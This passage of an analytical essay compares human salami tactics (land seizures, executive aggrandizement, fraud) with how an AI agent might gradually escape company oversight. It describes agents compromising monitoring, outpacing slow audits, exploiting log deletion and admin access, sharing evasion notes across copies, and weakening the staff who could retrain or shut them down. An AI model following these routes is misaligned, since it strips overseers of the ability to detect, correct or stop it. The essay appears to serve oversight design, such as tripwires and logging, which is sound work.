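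Miscalculation is the main danger for a state that seizes land. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, expecting Britain to accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet and retook them within three months. Altman found that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945. Most seizures could still end without war, but a small step can provoke a very large response when the other side cares more about it than expected. A three-hour overrun probably wouldn't provoke such a response, but an agent that tampered with a company's monitoring might provoke one it didn't expect.

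In slides published by NSI (2018), Altman suggests that the best defence is often a tripwire, a small force stationed where a rival might seize land. The force needn't be able to win, but its presence means the rival can't take the land without attacking soldiers, which makes a strong response much more likely. He gives West Berlin during the Cold War as a precedent. He doubts that clear warnings are enough, because a threat that deters an invasion may not be credible against the seizure of a few square miles.

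A company could set up something similar by making its systems automatically pause an agent that crosses a fixed limit. Nobody would then have to decide whether one small violation justified stopping the work. Waiting for that decision let OpenAI's September run continue after the alarm. But Altman warns that sending tripwire troops can itself provoke the other side, and that the troops may not be worth the risks and costs. A company would face an equivalent problem, because an automatic pause will also stop a lot of honest work, which gives managers a reason to loosen the limit.

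### Elected leaders who weaken the checks on them

The phrase "salami tactics" is usually credited to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who removed his rivals slice by slice in the 1940s. More recently, elected leaders have also used gradual methods, and some have gained control of the state.

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that classic military coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one at a time, usually through a vote in parliament, a referendum or a court ruling. Because each change is legal and has some public support, opponents find it hard to identify a moment when democracy ended. Bermeo's examples included Turkey and Ecuador.

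V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, finds that leaders typically attack the media and civil society first. This order makes sense for the leader, since journalists and campaigners are most likely to organise opposition to later steps. Attempts to change the constitution are also common.

Once such a decline begins, democracies seldom survive it. V-Dem cites Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that about 80 per cent of the episodes since 1900 that began in a democracy ended in its breakdown. Of the 49 episodes that began after 1993 and whose outcome is known, 41 ended that way. This is by far the highest success rate for small steps in any of the human records.

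Nord and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *When autocratization is reversed*. They found that 52 per cent of all declines in democracy since 1900, and 73 per cent of those in the last 30 years, turned into "U-turns", in which the country soon became more democratic again.

Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Boese and colleagues asked whether countries that started as democracies stopped being democracies during the decline. Nord and colleagues also included declines in countries that were already authoritarian, and counted a recovery even if democracy had broken down first. A country that lost its democracy in the third year and regained it in the seventh would count as a failure in the first study and a reversal in the second. This may also be why V-Dem can call democratic resilience historically unprecedented while reporting how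 often democracies break down.

Small steps, then, are often enough for a leader to gain control but much less reliable for keeping it. An AI that wanted permanent control would have to care about both. The recoveries may not be very reassuring about an AI, however, because many of them followed a change of government, and an AI doesn't have to stand for election or hand over to a successor when it gets old.

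It isn't clear that these leaders succeeded by getting better at taking power, because each step also weakened the people who might have stopped the next one. A leader who has replaced a country's senior judges doesn't need much skill to win his next court case. Small steps can therefore work without any practice if they remove the opposition. The agents in Cotra's scenario try to do this when they compromise the company's monitoring early on. This is a better argument for the incremental route than the claim that small steps teach an AI how to win a final struggle, because an AI that gradually removes its opposition might avoid that struggle.

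Secrecy also mattered much less to these leaders than to fraudsters or hackers. Newspapers reported on the new laws, and opposition parties complained about them. Opponents struggled to get enough people to agree that any particular law was worth a confrontation, and better detection alone wouldn't have solved that problem.

### The cases that nobody counted

The fraud and intrusion figures leave out the most successful offenders. ACFE's investigators can describe only the frauds that somebody found, and ACFE accepts that the true extent of fraud may never be measurable. Losses in the cases it studied totalled a little over $3.4 billion. Investigators estimate that organisations lose about 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud, which ACFE projects to more than $5.5 trillion a year worldwide. That estimate is little more than informed opinion, but even if it is ten times too high, the study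 covers less than 1 per cent of the losses.

This could make the median duration very misleading. Suppose investigators find half of all frauds, after a median of 12 months, and never find the other half. The published median would be 12 months, even if three quarters of all frauds lasted longer. A typical intrusion may also last much longer than Mandiant's 14 days, because the best-hidden intrusions are never counted.

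The political record has the opposite bias. Researchers count an episode only when a country's democracy has declined substantially. If parliament immediately rejects a leader's plan to take over the courts, there may be no decline to record. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies only to leaders who had already made considerable progress. For an AI, the equivalent would be its chance of success after it had already weakened several of the company's checks.

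Seizures of land are easier to count because they are public. But the record omits states that planned a seizure and then decided against it, so it can't show how often a threat of retaliation worked.

These biases make it impossible to combine the four records into one success rate. The fraud and intrusion figures probably overstate how easy small steps are to catch, while the political figures probably overstate how likely they are to succeed.

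### Where an AI's position is different

The most obvious difference between an AI agent and a human fraudster is speed. A typical fraud comes to light after about a year, so an employee who steals once a week takes about 50 steps in that time. An AI agent could take 50 in an afternoon. This would help it evade slow or infrequent checks, such as a colleague's growing suspicion or an annual audit, but not software that examines every action. If a company supervises its agents as it supervises its staff, an entire series of thefts may happen between two reviews.

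An AI also lacks some of the habits that give people away. ACFE found that 84 per cent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means. An AI agent makes no personal purchases that colleagues might notice, and it may not have colleagues who would report it. Employers discover fraud mainly through tips, but none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tell a human. Developers could try to train agents to report one another and give them a channel for reports, as many employers do for staff, but this would work only if some agents were willing to use it.

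On the other hand, a company can record nearly everything an agent does, including at least some of its written reasoning. No employer can do this with a person. In ACFE's data, surveillance and monitoring caught frauds after a median of six months, half the time that tips took, so good records could more than make up for the missing informants. But the company has to keep the records and review them. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days loses much of this advantage against a patient agent, and one that gives the agent administrator access may not be able to trust its remaining logs.

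Copying could help either the AI or the company trying to catch it. A dismissed thief takes away most of what they learned about the company's checks, but if one copy of an AI is caught, the others may still have its notes and can use them the next day. The copies are also likely to share the same habits, so once a company understands how one copy hid its overruns, it can search every other copy's records for the same trick. Catching one dishonest accountant, by comparison, reveals little about the rest of the department.

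A developer can retrain every copy of a model it controls or stop running the model, and neither response has a real human equivalent. An employer can dismiss a thief but can't make the thief honest, and a country that repels an invasion still has to live beside the invader. Early discovery is therefore potentially much worse for an AI than for an embezzler, who can look for another job. Retraining may fail, though, as in Christiano's example of a model that learns to avoid only the tampering that people would eventually notice, and it can't reach copies running on somebody else's computers.

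Elected leaders also start out with people who can remove them, and those who succeed in gaining more power weaken these people before they act. For an AI, this would mean gaining influence over its own training, its monitoring or the staff who decide whether to keep it running. Until then, it is more like the employee with a forged invoice, whose employer can end the scheme as soon as somebody checks the accounts.
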